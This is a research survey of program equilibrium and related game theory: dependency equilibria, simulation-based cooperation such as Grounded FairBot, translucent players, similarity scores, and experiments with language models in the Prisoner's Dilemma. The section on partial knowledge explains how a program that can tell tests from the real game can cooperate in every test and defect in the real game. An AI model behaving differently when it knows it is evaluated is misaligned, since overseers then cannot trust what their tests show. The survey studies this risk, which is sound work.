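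Let $P$ be a probability distribution over pairs of actions. If Player 1 takes action $a$, Player 1's conditional expected payoff is

$$\sum_b P(b \mid a)\, u_1(a, b),$$

where $b$ ranges over Player 2's actions. $P$ is a dependency equilibrium if every action that a player might take has the highest conditional expected payoff available to that player.

The Prisoner's Dilemma has many dependency equilibria. In one of them, both players cooperate with probability 3/8, both defect with probability 3/8, and each of the other two outcomes has probability 1/8. If Player 1 cooperates, Player 2 cooperates with probability 3/4, so Player 1 expects a payoff of 1.5. If Player 1 defects, Player 2 cooperates with probability 1/4, so Player 1 expects $\tfrac14 \times 3 + \tfrac34 \times 1$, which is also 1.5. More generally, for every $p$ between 0 and 1, the game has a dependency equilibrium in which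 each player cooperates with probability $p$ and expects a payoff of $1 + p$.

At $p = 1$ both players are certain to cooperate, so the formula for the expected payoff from defecting would divide by zero. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) explains that the definition therefore uses a limit in such cases. Suppose both players cooperate with probability close to 1 and otherwise almost always defect together. A player who defects then expects a payoff of about 1, compared with about 2 from cooperating. As the probability of defection shrinks to zero, this becomes certain mutual cooperation, which is therefore a dependency equilibrium, as is mutual defection.

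A correlated equilibrium can't support cooperation here, because a player the mediator tells to cooperate uses the same probabilities for the opponent's move when evaluating either action. In a dependency equilibrium, those probabilities depend on which action the player is evaluating.

Spohn proved a folk theorem for these equilibria, and *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) extends it to games with private information. In an ordinary game, the theorem covers any definite pair of actions that both players prefer to some Nash equilibrium. Friedman's theorem for repeated games has a similar condition, but Spohn's players don't punish each other. A player who deviates takes this as evidence that the other player is deviating too.

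Some outcomes that a shared coin can produce are not dependency equilibria. In the coordination game, each player gets 1.5 on average with the coin, but Player 1 expects 2 after choosing A and only 1 after choosing B. Player 1 would therefore choose A every time. The best equal payoff in a dependency equilibrium is an average of 1 each. The players get this if they both play A with probability 1/3, both play B with probability 1/3, and each play their own favourite with probability 1/3.

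Games usually have far more dependency equilibria than Nash equilibria. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) places Nash equilibria at one end of a range, where players act independently, and dependency equilibria at the other, where players collaborate completely. Dependency equilibria are harder to compute than correlated equilibria because their conditions are nonlinear. *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria* (2022) quotes Spohn calling the computation "a messy business".

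### Agents that predict themselves

Spohn's definition doesn't explain why a player would believe that the opponent's action depends on the player's. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, derive such beliefs from a model of learning. An ordinary Bayesian agent has hypotheses about its environment and updates them only on what it observes. Their agent has hypotheses about whole universes that include the agent, so it also updates them on its own actions.

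Suppose, for illustration, that an agent in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma believes with probability $w$ that its opponent is an exact copy and will make the same move. Otherwise, the opponent cooperates with probability $s$ whatever the agent does. When the agent considers cooperating, it rules out the universes in which both copies defect, and when it considers defecting, it rules out those in which both cooperate. Its expected payoffs are:

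- cooperate: $2w + 2s(1-w)$
- defect: $1 + 2s(1-w)$

The agent therefore cooperates if $w$ is greater than 1/2. It only needs to think it likely enough that the two are alike, so it doesn't need to see the opponent's source code.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that agents will often have good reason to believe this. Two AI systems may come from the same base model, or may have found similar solutions to the same task. They also show that the belief follows from a preference for simple hypotheses. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two different agents, because much of the description of one agent also applies to the other. Agents that initially assign higher probability to universes with shorter descriptions therefore expect some similarity before they have observed anything.

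With a grain of truth, such agents converge to approximate subjective embedded equilibria, in which each plays a best reply to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the other agents are. Under further conditions they approach an embedded equilibrium, in which those beliefs are also correct. These conditions matter because an agent learns only from what happens. One that always cooperates never sees how its opponent would have acted had it defected, so a mistaken belief could keep it cooperating.

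### Is the dependence a reason to cooperate?

The dispute about superrationality arises again here. Causal decision theorists such as David Lewis defend defecting even against an exact copy, because your choice doesn't cause the copy's. Evidential decision theorists recommend the action you would be happiest to learn you had taken, which is cooperation when you play against a copy.

According to Meulemans and colleagues, Arif Ahmed defends the evidential view with cases in which causal decision theory leads people to make inconsistent choices over time. Spohn also considers dependency equilibria rational, but his argument allows for causal links between the players' decision processes, so he doesn't rely on evidence alone.

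Meulemans and colleagues favour the evidential view, partly because agents that take similarities into account make better predictions on average. This is a good reason to expect a copy to match your move, but a causal decision theorist can accept the prediction and still defect, correctly expecting the copy to defect too. Watching copies play each other wouldn't settle the dispute, since both sides expect the copies to make the same move.

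## Cooperation by simulating the opponent, 2019 to 2025

A player with access to its opponent's source code can predict the opponent's move by running the code, without a proof or an oracle. The obvious program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, like J. V. Howard's TAT-FOR-TAT, runs the opponent's program and copies its move. But two such programs would run each other forever and never return a move.

Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018, in print 2019) solved the problem by adding a random exit. His program is called Grounded FairBot in this report.

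```
GroundedFairBot(opponent's source code):
    with probability ε:
        return C
    otherwise:
        run the opponent's program against GroundedFairBot
        return the same move
```

When two copies meet, each run has a probability ε of ending the chain. The probability that the chain continues beyond $n$ runs is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, so the programs halt with probability one. A chain has $1/\varepsilon$ runs on average. If ε is 0.1, the average is 10, and about one chain in 200 has more than 50. However long the chain, its deepest run returns C and all the others copy it, so both players cooperate.

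The random exit also determines which outcome the programs reach. If $q$ is the probability that Grounded FairBot cooperates with its copy, then

$$q = \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)q,$$

and the only solution is $q = 1$. For two plain copiers the equation would be $q = q$, which any probability satisfies. If the exit returned D instead of C, two copies would always defect.

### What a defector gains

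Grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot only when it takes the random exit, which happens with probability ε. DefectBot's expected payoff is therefore $3\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon) = 1 + 2\varepsilon$, while a program that cooperates gets 2. So cooperation is a best reply when ε is at most 1/2. If ε is 0.1, for example, DefectBot gets 1.2.

Defecting only some of the time doesn't help. A program that cooperates with probability $q$ expects

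$$1 - q + 2\big(\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)q\big) = 1 + 2\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)q,$$

which is highest at $q = 1$ if ε is below 1/2. Nor can it cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real match, because it receives the same input in both. Two Grounded FairBots are therefore a program equilibrium.

However, Grounded FairBot is slightly exploitable. Against DefectBot it gets $1 - \varepsilon$, while defecting would guarantee it 1. Lowering $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces this loss from 0.1 to 0.01, but increases the average length of a chain from 10 runs to 100.

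### Simulations as earlier rounds

In repeated play, cooperation requires a probability of at least 1/2 that another round follows. Grounded FairBot likewise needs $1-\varepsilon$, its probability of simulating the opponent, to be at least 1/2, because each nested simulation corresponds to an earlier round. The deepest run is like round 1, where tit for tat cooperates without having seen any moves, and each later run copies the opponent's move from the round before. In a repeated game with discount factor $1-\varepsilon$, a constant defector's average payoff against tit for tat is $1+2\varepsilon$, the same as against Grounded FairBot.

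Oesterheld's general construction turns a repeated-game strategy into a program for a one-shot game. The strategy must consist of an opening move and a reply to each possible last move by the opponent. The program plays the opening move with probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's program and plays the strategy's reply to the resulting move. Oesterheld proves that the program inherits properties of the original strategy, such as how far an opponent can exploit it.

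Suppose two players can each contribute up to \$10 to a joint project. A cautious strategy contributes nothing in the first round and then \$1 more than the other player did in the last round, up to the limit. When two programs built from this strategy play each other, the contribution rises by \$1 with each level of simulation. If ε is 0.01, there are at least ten simulations about 90% of the time, so each program usually contributes the full \$10. Against an opponent that never contributes, such a program loses at most \$1.

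A program in this construction sees only the opponent's last move, so it can't follow strategies that need more information. Grim trigger, for example, has to know whether the opponent has ever defected. *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), an interview, also gives the example of a strategy that repeats its own last move if the opponent cooperated and otherwise switches, which requires the program to know its own last move.

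### Three or more players

Simulation becomes harder with three players. Suppose each program exits at random with probability ε and otherwise runs both of the others. Each run starts $2(1-\varepsilon)$ new runs on average, so if ε is small, new runs appear faster than old ones end. The probability $h$ that a run ever finishes satisfies $h = \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)h^2$. When ε is below 1/2, the relevant solution is $h = \varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$. At ε = 0.1, each program has a one in nine chance of returning a move.

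Cooper and colleagues show that running one opponent, chosen at random, is sometimes enough to sustain cooperation. In their three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperator gives 1 point to every player, including itself, while a defector gives nothing and gets 2, so defecting gains a player one point. If Player 1 always defects and the others copy whichever program they run, each of them defects with probability $(1-\varepsilon)/(1+\varepsilon)$. Player 1 loses a point for each of those defections, so it doesn't gain on average by defecting if ε is at most 1/3.

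Copying a random opponent fails when the punisher needs to know who defected first. In another of their games, Players 2 and 3 each choose between giving everybody 3 and taking 8 for themselves. Player 1 can take 3 from either of them and give it to the other. Player 2 gains 5 by defecting, and Player 3 can reduce that gain by only 3 by defecting in return, so deterring Player 2 also requires a punishment from Player 1. But if Player 1 runs only Player 2's program and sees a defection, it can't tell whether Player 2 defected first or was punishing Player 3.

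Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by having each program decide how deep its simulation will go before it runs anything.

1. The program receives a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. It counts how many come before the first number below ε. This count, $T$, is the number of earlier rounds.
2. If $T$ is 0, the program plays its opening move.
3. Otherwise, it runs all the players' programs, including its own, for each earlier round. It gives them the same sequence with some of the first numbers removed, so they count fewer earlier rounds.
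4. It then chooses a move based on the whole history.

Every simulated program has a smaller $T$ than the program that runs it, so the process halts. Each program can also detect who defected first and can use grim trigger.

The number of runs still grows quickly. With three players and $T = 10$, a program would make over a million runs, because each simulated program repeats the simulations of all the rounds before it. Only 30 of these runs are distinct, one for each player in each earlier round. The programs halt with probability one, but for small $\varepsilon$ their expected running time is infinite unless they store and reuse results. Reusing results makes it finite, and it then grows only polynomially in $1/\varepsilon$.

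### With shared randomness

Cooper and colleagues first suppose that all the programs receive the same random sequence, and they prove a folk theorem for any number of players. If ε is small enough, the programs can support all feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than the individually rational minimum, including those that require correlated play. In the coordination game, for example, the shared sequence can replace the shared coin and give each player 1.5.

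A player might try to avoid punishment by having its program draw private random numbers. The simulated program could then cooperate while the real one defected. No algorithm can always determine whether private random numbers affect a program's move, but detecting whether the program reads them is easy. The programs in the equilibrium can therefore punish any program that reads them.

### Without shared randomness

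If each program has its own random sequence, simulation can't support every outcome in Tennenholtz's folk theorem. Cooper and colleagues show this with three pirates who divide 30 gold pieces. If they all cooperate, they get 10 each. A lone defector gets 14 and the cooperators get nothing. If two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does, so 10 each is feasible and individually rational. A lawyer hired by only one pirate can't stop a defector.

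Suppose Pirate 1 submits a program that defects with probability 3/4. The program decides using the number just after the first one below ε in its random sequence. When another program simulates several earlier rounds, this number stays in place, so Pirate 1 defects in all the simulated rounds or in none.

The other two programs run their simulations with separate random sequences. Each sees a defection with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other and of what Pirate 1 really does. Even at 3/4, both hire the lawyer with probability only 9/16, and Pirate 1 then gets 9. Otherwise Pirate 1 gets 14 with probability 3/4 and 10 with probability 1/4, an average of 13. Overall, Pirate 1 expects

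$$\tfrac{9}{16} \times 9 + \tfrac{7}{16} \times 13 = 10.75,$$

which is more than the 10 from cooperating. If the others punish by defecting instead, Pirate 1 still expects about 10.66. With a shared sequence and a small ε, the others would almost always hire the lawyer exactly when Pirate 1 defected, so it would expect only about 9.25.

More elaborate simulations don't solve the problem. Cooper and colleagues consider any programs that use the others' code only by running it and that don't deliberately run forever to punish someone. Each program's simulations reach some random depth, and the program can observe only what the others do at smaller depths.

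Suppose such programs could sustain cooperation among the pirates. Let $t$ be the greatest depth that Pirate 1's program reaches with probability at least 3/4, and suppose Pirate 1 defects at that depth. An unpunished defection gains 4 and a punished one loses 1, so Pirate 2 must notice with probability at least 3/4. Pirate 2's program must therefore reach depth $t+1$ at least that often. But Pirate 2 could then defect at depth $t+1$, so Pirate 1's program would have to reach depth $t+2$ with probability at least 3/4. This contradicts the choice of $t$.

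Programs that compare texts avoid this difficulty because both of the other pirates would always notice the changed program. A simulation shows only one sample of what a program does, so two players who take separate samples may disagree about whether to punish.

Simulation without shared randomness still works in many games. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the players' actions, provided that everyone gets strictly more than their minimum. The Prisoner's Dilemma and the game in which Player 1 transfers points between the other two are both of this kind. In the transfer game, full cooperation is an equilibrium if ε is below 1/6.

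Simulating the opponent more than once can also help. In a trust game, Player 1 can keep \$3 or send it to Player 2, which doubles it to \$6. Player 2 can then be fair and return \$4, or be greedy and keep everything. Suppose Player 2's program is greedy with probability $g$. If Player 1 runs that program once and sends the money only if the result is fair, Player 2's expected payoff is $(1-g)(2+4g)$ dollars. This is \$2.25 at $g = 1/4$, more than the \$2 from always being fair. If Player 1 runs the program twice and requires two fair results, the expected payoff is $(1-g)^2(2+4g)$, which is never more than \$2. Always being fair is then a best response for Player 2, and the two programs form an equilibrium.

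### Paying to simulate

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to simulate the other and learn their move before acting. In the main example, Alice is deciding whether to let a company called Bobble use an AI system to invest her savings of \$100,000. If the AI cooperates, she and Bobble each gain \$25,000. If it defects, Bobble takes her savings and the profit. She can pay \$7,000 to simulate the AI first, and then trust it only if it cooperates in the simulation. The table gives payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

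| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Walk out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Simulate first** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without simulation, Bobble's AI is so likely to defect in equilibrium that Alice walks out. Simulation adds an equilibrium in which she simulates with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts the AI without checking. Bobble then expects 25 from cooperating and $\tfrac16 \times 150 = 25$ from defecting, so it is willing to do either. Its AI defects with probability 0.07. By simulating, Alice avoids an expected loss of $0.07 \times 100 = 7$, exactly the price of the simulation. She expects \$16,250 and Bobble expects \$25,000, so both do better than if she walked out. (Walking out remains an equilibrium, because Alice won't pay to check an AI that she expects to defect.)

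At any positive price of simulation below \$20,000, Alice must simulate with probability 5/6 to keep Bobble indifferent. A lower price therefore doesn't make her simulate more often, but it reduces how often Bobble's AI defects, which raises her payoff.

These results assume that a simulation reveals what the AI will actually do. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) also considers simulations that reveal only the probabilities of its actions. In the example above, Alice would trust an AI if she knew its probability of defecting was just below 20%. If she always simulated, Bobble could choose such an AI and expect nearly \$50,000. Alice's expected gain would be almost zero even before she paid for the simulation, so she would have no reason to pay for it.

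Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation can benefit both players in a broad class of trust games, where the only obstacle to cooperation is that one player can't trust the other. In other games it can hurt the player who simulates. In the following game, Player 1 chooses a row and Player 2 a column.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Left is better for Player 2 whatever Player 1 does, so Player 1 chooses Down and gets 2, while Player 2 gets 1. But if Player 2 knows that Player 1 will simulate it and then choose the best reply, Player 2 is in effect the leader and prefers Right. Player 1 replies with Up, so Player 1 gets 1 and Player 2 gets 2.

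In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, only the simulator can benefit. Simulation can also leave both players worse off when one of them will cooperate only if it can keep its plans private. In other games, the best outcome for both requires that simulating reduce the simulator's payoff, but not by so much that neither player would do it.

### Simulating the game together

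Players can watch a shared simulation of their game instead of each simulating the other separately. One simulation isn't enough to produce cooperation, because the real players know that nobody is simulating them and defect whatever they have seen. This is like playing the Prisoner's Dilemma twice when only the second round counts.

Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, let players watch a simulation of their game, in which the simulated players can watch a simulation of their own, and so on. Each time the players request a simulation, a device runs it with probability $p$ and otherwise makes them act immediately. Only the real players' actions determine the payoffs, but a player can't tell whether it is real or simulated.

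Suppose both players use grim trigger, and one of them has seen nothing but cooperation. However many simulations it has watched, the probability that it is real is $1-p$. If it defects, it gets 3 if it is real. If it is simulated, the players above it will see the defection and defect, so the real player gets 1. Its expected payoff from defecting is

$$3(1-p) + p = 3 - 2p,$$

which is no more than the 2 from cooperating if $p$ is at least 1/2. If the device runs each simulation with probability 0.99, defecting yields only 1.02.

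Kovarik and colleagues prove that this game is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game with discount factor $p$. The real move comes after exactly $k$ simulations with probability $p^k(1-p)$, which is also the weight that the move after $k$ earlier rounds has in the repeated game's average payoff. The folk theorem for repeated games therefore applies to any number of players. The pirates can sustain full cooperation because they all see the same defections and can hire the lawyer together.

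The device also supports unfair outcomes. For example, grim trigger could force one player to accept exploitation whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. Kovarik and colleagues expect such outcomes to be uncommon, because players must agree to use the device and will probably do so only if they expect to gain.

If players know the maximum number of simulations, cooperation fails as it does in a repeated game with a known last round. Suppose at most three simulations can run, each with probability 0.8. A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma who has seen three simulations knows that the current game is real and defects. By backward induction, a player who has seen fewer also defects.

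As with exchanged source code, causal decision theorists can accept this kind of cooperation, because the real players observe the simulated moves before they act.

The main practical difficulty is ensuring that players can't tell whether they are in a simulation. Kovarik and colleagues think this is possible for simple tasks. Two donors could each give a trusted third party a program that decides how much to donate based on the simulated donations. The programs would receive only a list of numbers, which would look the same in a simulation as in reality. If the programs needed access to the donors' online bank accounts, the third party would have to build convincing copies of the banking systems too.

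### Comparing proof and simulation

Two DupocBots, which rely on proofs, need a proof budget above a fixed threshold to cooperate with each other, and defectors then can't exploit them at all. Grounded FairBot, which simulates its opponent, has no such threshold, but halving its loss against defectors doubles the average number of simulation runs. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* calls simulation the more intuitive approach but notes that it can take a long time.

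In his interview with Oesterheld, Filan objects that two Grounded FairBots waste time calling each other over and over. Oesterheld replies that a clever compiler could recognise this pattern, draw the depth of the simulation at random, and skip the calls. For two Grounded FairBots it could return C, since the result is the same at every depth. Filan points out that such a compiler would be checking for certain simple proofs.

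Simulation is more practical than proof when the opponent is hard to analyse. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what a large neural network will do, whereas a simulating program only has to run it. But if the opponent runs forever, Grounded FairBot does too unless it takes the random exit, while a program with a proof budget always stops. Against a plain copier, one random exit is enough for both programs to halt and cooperate.

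The two methods also treat random opponents differently. Against an opponent that cooperates with probability 0.95, DupocBot defects because it can't prove that the opponent will cooperate, while Grounded FairBot with ε = 0.1 cooperates with probability 0.955. Proof-based programs can be adapted to reason about probabilities. Oesterheld treats the random bits as part of a program's input, so a claim about a probability becomes a claim about how many strings of bits lead to cooperation. He uses this to show that Grounded FairBot can also cooperate with proof-based programs.

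Like FairBot, Grounded FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot instead of exploiting it. Filan would prefer a program that first checks whether the opponent would cooperate even if the program itself defected. But if every program runs two simulations, the number of simulations can explode, as it does with three players.

Oesterheld isn't sure that cooperating with CooperateBot is always a mistake. Suppose the other player picks a program at random from a list. The first program is CooperateBot, and each later one cooperates only if you cooperate with the program before it. Defecting against one program gains you 1, but you lose 2 against the next program because it then defects. If each program is $1-\varepsilon$ times as likely as the one before it and ε is at most 1/2, defecting is not worth it, so you should cooperate with every program on the list, including CooperateBot.

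## Partial knowledge of the opponent, 2013 to 2026

The programs in the previous sections read or run each other's complete source code, but real players usually know much less. A company may hear only rumours about a rival's plans, and someone who can question an AI system may have no access to its code. David Gauthier's constrained maximisers recognised each other only some of the time, and researchers have since built more detailed models of partial knowledge.

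### Plans that may leak

*Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) describes two firms that each decide whether to sue the other. A firm gains a little by suing and loses a lot by being sued, so the two are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each discusses its decision privately with its board, but the decision may leak, and a firm that learns it is about to be sued will sue too. Halpern and Pass call such players translucent because each believes the other might find out about a change of plan and respond to it.

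Suppose both players intend to cooperate, and a plan to defect leaks with probability $\varepsilon$. With the standard payoffs, a defector gets 3 if the plan stays secret and 1 if it leaks, so defecting yields

$$3(1-\varepsilon) + \varepsilon = 3 - 2\varepsilon.$$

Cooperating yields 2, so it is at least as good if the leak probability is at least 1/2.

This calculation assumes that the other player will cooperate unless there is a leak. *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) lets a player doubt this. If the player expects the other to cooperate with probability $\beta$, cooperating yields $2\beta$ and defecting yields $1 + 2\beta(1-\varepsilon)$, so cooperating is better if $\varepsilon\beta > 1/2$. A player who is 60% sure of the other's cooperation needs a leak probability above 5/6. If $\beta$ is 1/2 or less, cooperating isn't better even when a leak is certain, because the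 other player was too likely to defect anyway.

More generally, if cooperating costs a player $c$ and gives the other $b$, cooperation is better when $\varepsilon\beta b > c$. This fits experiments in which people cooperate more when the benefit is larger or the cost is smaller. But these people usually play anonymously through computers, so their plans can't leak. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people bring their beliefs from everyday life, where facial expressions can reveal a plan. They cite evidence that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies. The experiments don't measure $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$, which describe what a player believes, so the fit only modestly supports this explanation.

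A firm's reaction to a leak might also leak, as might the other firm's reaction to that, and so on without end. Halpern and Pass give each player a belief about where this chain would end if the player changed strategy, without modeling the leaks themselves. Players don't have to specify a rule for reacting to the others, as they do in Nigel Howard's metagames, or know one another's programs, as they do in a program game.

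Such beliefs can justify many choices. A strategy is certain to be irrational only if its best possible payoff is lower than another strategy's worst. Cooperation passes this test because it can yield 2, while defection can yield as little as 1, and defection passes too. Halpern and Pass prove that if players are rational, believe that the others would stay rational whatever they themselves did, and so on, they can play exactly the strategies that remain after repeatedly eliminating those that fail the test.

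The test does settle some games. Suppose two players each name a whole number from 1 to 100. Both receive the smaller number, and a player who named the larger one gets an extra 0.5. Naming 1 yields at most 1, while any other number yields at least 1.5, so nobody names 1. Then nobody names 2, since that yields at most 2 and any higher number now yields at least 2.5. The argument continues until only 100 is left.

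In an equilibrium between translucent players, payoffs must also be individually rational. This leaves only mutual cooperation and mutual defection as possible outcomes of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same two as for Rubinstein's machines that recognise their own descriptions.

### A single number for similarity

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives each program a single number that measures how different the two programs are. A trusted mediator might supply this number, or the programs might detect that they come from the same code base. A single number is also easier to use in machine learning than source code, because a neural network that reads its opponent needs an input at least as large as the opponent's network.

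In their simplest example, each player submits a threshold, and the program cooperates if the difference it observes is no higher than the threshold. For thresholds $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, each program observes

$$|\theta_1 - \theta_2| + \text{noise},$$

where the noise is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program. If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate. Suppose Player 1 lowers its threshold by $x$, where $x$ is at most 1/2. The observed difference rises by $x$, so Player 2 defects with probability $x$. Player 1 faces the same rise and also has a lower threshold, so it defects with probability $2x$. With the standard payoffs, Player 1 gains $2x$ from its own defections and loses $2x$ from Player 2's, so it exactly breaks even. If mutual cooperation yields 3 and lone defection 4, Player 1 loses $x$.

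Two thresholds of 1 are therefore an equilibrium, but so are any two equal thresholds between 0 and 1. With thresholds of 0.3, for example, each program cooperates 30% of the time. Always defecting is an equilibrium too.

The type of noise also matters. If the noise follows a bell curve, the standard payoffs allow an equilibrium only when the thresholds are equal and no higher than the value where the curve peaks. Each program then cooperates at most half the time.

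Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem for these games. For any individually rational outcome that two players can reach by randomising independently, some measure of difference makes it an equilibrium. Tennenholtz's theorem covers the same set of outcomes. The proof needs only a measure that is 0 if the programs are exactly the agreed pair and 1 otherwise. Each program plays its part of the agreement if it receives a 0 and punishes the other player if it receives a 1.

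That measure has little to do with similarity. To support an agreement in which Player 1 always cooperates and Player 2 cooperates two thirds of the time, it has to rate the two different programs as alike and two copies of Player 1's program as different. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore prove another theorem for more natural measures, which must satisfy three conditions:

- The measure treats both players alike.
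- No program looks more similar to a given program than its own copy does.
- A program can look as different as possible whatever action it takes, so a high number reveals nothing about the opponent's move.

The game must also be symmetric, and each payoff must be a sum of separate contributions from the players' actions, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An equilibrium then gives both players the same payoff if no other equilibrium is better for one player and at least as good for the other. Otherwise, the player who got less could do better by copying the other's program. The theorem doesn't cover the coordination game, where the effect of one player's action on the payoffs depends on the other player's action.

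### Learning to cooperate with similar programs

A learning program may not find a cooperative equilibrium even when one exists. Oesterheld and colleagues tested this with neural networks in a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each network outputs a mathematical function instead of choosing C or D, and the closer this function is to a fixed target, the more the network cooperates. Each network gets −1 for full mutual cooperation and −5 for mutual defection. The networks took turns, each improving its own payoff against the other's current behaviour.

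In 26 runs from random starting points, the networks generally learned to defect against each other, with an average payoff of −5.26. A network gains from cooperating with similar opponents only if its opponent already does the same, and a randomly initialized network almost never does.

In another 28 runs, each network first trained to do well against both a copy of itself and randomly generated opponents. This taught it to cooperate when the difference was low and defect when it was high. When the networks then trained against each other, 26 of the runs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 was −2.77, a little closer to full cooperation than to defection. The two networks' payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average, in line with the theorem about equal payoffs.

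The networks cooperated almost fully after the first stage but later became less cooperative. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that practice against random opponents may not prepare a network for an opponent trained to exploit it.

### Language models with similarity scores

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine language models how similar they were to their opponent in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, using scores from 0% to 100%. When similarity wasn't mentioned, eight of the nine defected essentially every time. Six of those eight cooperated more as the score rose, and reached full cooperation at a score between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation peaked at 70% of games at a score of 80%, and it never cooperated at higher scores. Each rate comes from only ten games.

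In their written reasoning, the models mostly justified cooperation as the best way to raise their own payoff and rarely mentioned the total payoff. Many treated the score as the probability that the other player would choose the same action.

Kundu and colleagues turn this reasoning into an equilibrium concept. A player who considers a new strategy assumes that the other will make the same change with probability $b$ and otherwise keep its current strategy. At $b = 0$ this is Nash equilibrium, and at $b = 1$ the players act as exact copies. If both cooperate, a player with the standard payoffs expects $3(1-b) + b = 3 - 2b$ from defecting, the same formula as for leaks. If both defect, a player expects $2b$ from cooperating. So the only equilibrium is mutual defection when $b < 1/2$ and mutual cooperation when $b > 1/2$. Unlike translucent players, who expect a leak to cause the other's defection,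 these players treat their own choice as evidence about the other's. A causal decision theorist would reject that reasoning, as some of the models did.

The experiments also showed that a score can affect behaviour without containing any information. Three models often cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, and some responded to scores that were pure noise. Such models are easy to exploit. The equilibria of Oesterheld and colleagues avoid this problem only because the score depends on the programs that the players submit.

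### Programs that receive a belief

Duclaux and colleagues give each program a belief about its opponent, which assigns a probability to each program it might be facing. A transparency map determines which belief each opponent produces. Under full transparency, the belief assigns probability 1 to the actual opponent. With no transparency, every opponent produces the same belief, so choosing a program amounts to choosing an action in the base game.

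Programs such as DupocBot need a rule for acting on uncertain beliefs. In this model, a program adds up the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with if it were certain of facing them. It cooperates if the total reaches a fixed level, called its caution. Suppose DupocBot assigns probability 0.7 to facing another DupocBot and 0.3 to facing DefectBot. It cooperates if its caution is 0.6 and defects if its caution is 0.8. DupocBot can now be exploited, because a defector may produce the same belief as a cooperator.

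### When partial knowledge changes nothing

Partial knowledge supports no new pure equilibrium outcomes if both players can always switch to a program that takes any chosen action but looks the same to the opponent. Duclaux and colleagues prove that only the base game's pure Nash equilibria then remain:

1. Take a program equilibrium in which the players' actions are $a_1$ and $a_2$. Let $x$ be Player 1's best reply to $a_2$ in the base game.
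2. By assumption, Player 1 has a program that plays $x$ on the belief it receives in this equilibrium, and that looks the same to Player 2 as Player 1's current program.
3. If Player 1 switches to it, Player 2's program receives the same belief as before and still plays $a_2$. Player 2's program hasn't changed, so Player 1's new program receives the expected belief and plays $x$.
4. Player 1 could therefore get the payoff of $x$ against $a_2$. Since the original pair is an equilibrium, $a_1$ must do at least as well, so it is also a best reply to $a_2$.
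5. The same argument shows that $a_2$ is a best reply to $a_1$, so the two actions are a Nash equilibrium.

Conversely, every pure Nash equilibrium survives, as it does under full transparency, because constant programs ignore their beliefs.

The result applies to testing. Suppose Player 2 knows only how Player 1's program behaves on certain test inputs. If programs can tell the real game from the tests, Player 1 can submit one that cooperates in every test and defects in the real game. Player 2 can then learn a lot about the program from testing, but this knowledge doesn't support any cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Recursive simulations have the same weakness if players can tell whether they are in a simulation.

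### Eight programs under full transparency

The theorem doesn't determine how much transparency is enough for cooperation, so Duclaux and colleagues also ran experiments. Their Prisoner's Dilemma has payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 3 for a lone defector and −1 for a lone cooperator. Each player chooses one of eight programs and may choose at random. Four of the programs are CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot, and the other four run their opponents against simpler programs.

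| Program | Rule |
|---|---|
| **TitForTatBot** | Copies the opponent's move against CooperateBot |
| **DBot** | Does the opposite of the opponent's move against DefectBot |
| **OBot** | Cooperates if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| **EBot** | Defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot; otherwise cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or a plain copier |

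Under full transparency, the game has 21 extreme equilibria, from which one can build all the others by mixing. They fall into three groups:

- In 16 of them, both players always cooperate and get 2 each.
- In one, each player chooses CooperateBot with probability 1/2, OBot with probability 1/3 and EBot with probability 1/6. Both cooperate with probability 11/18, and each expects 1.5.
- In the other four, both players always defect and get 0.

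In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players choose DupocBot with probability at least 1/9. DupocBot deters programs that would exploit the other cooperators. For example, each player might choose CooperateBot with probability 2/3 and DupocBot with probability 1/3. DefectBot would get 3 from CooperateBot and 0 from DupocBot, an average of 2, which is no better than cooperating. If CooperateBot were any more likely, a player would do better by choosing DefectBot.

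Duclaux and colleagues then simulated populations in which successful programs become more common. A program with share $s$ of the population grows at the rate

$$s \times (\text{its average payoff} - \text{the population's average payoff}).$$

All 1,000 populations, which started with random shares of the eight programs, reached full cooperation. In 955 of them, CooperateBot, DupocBot and TitForTatBot survived together.

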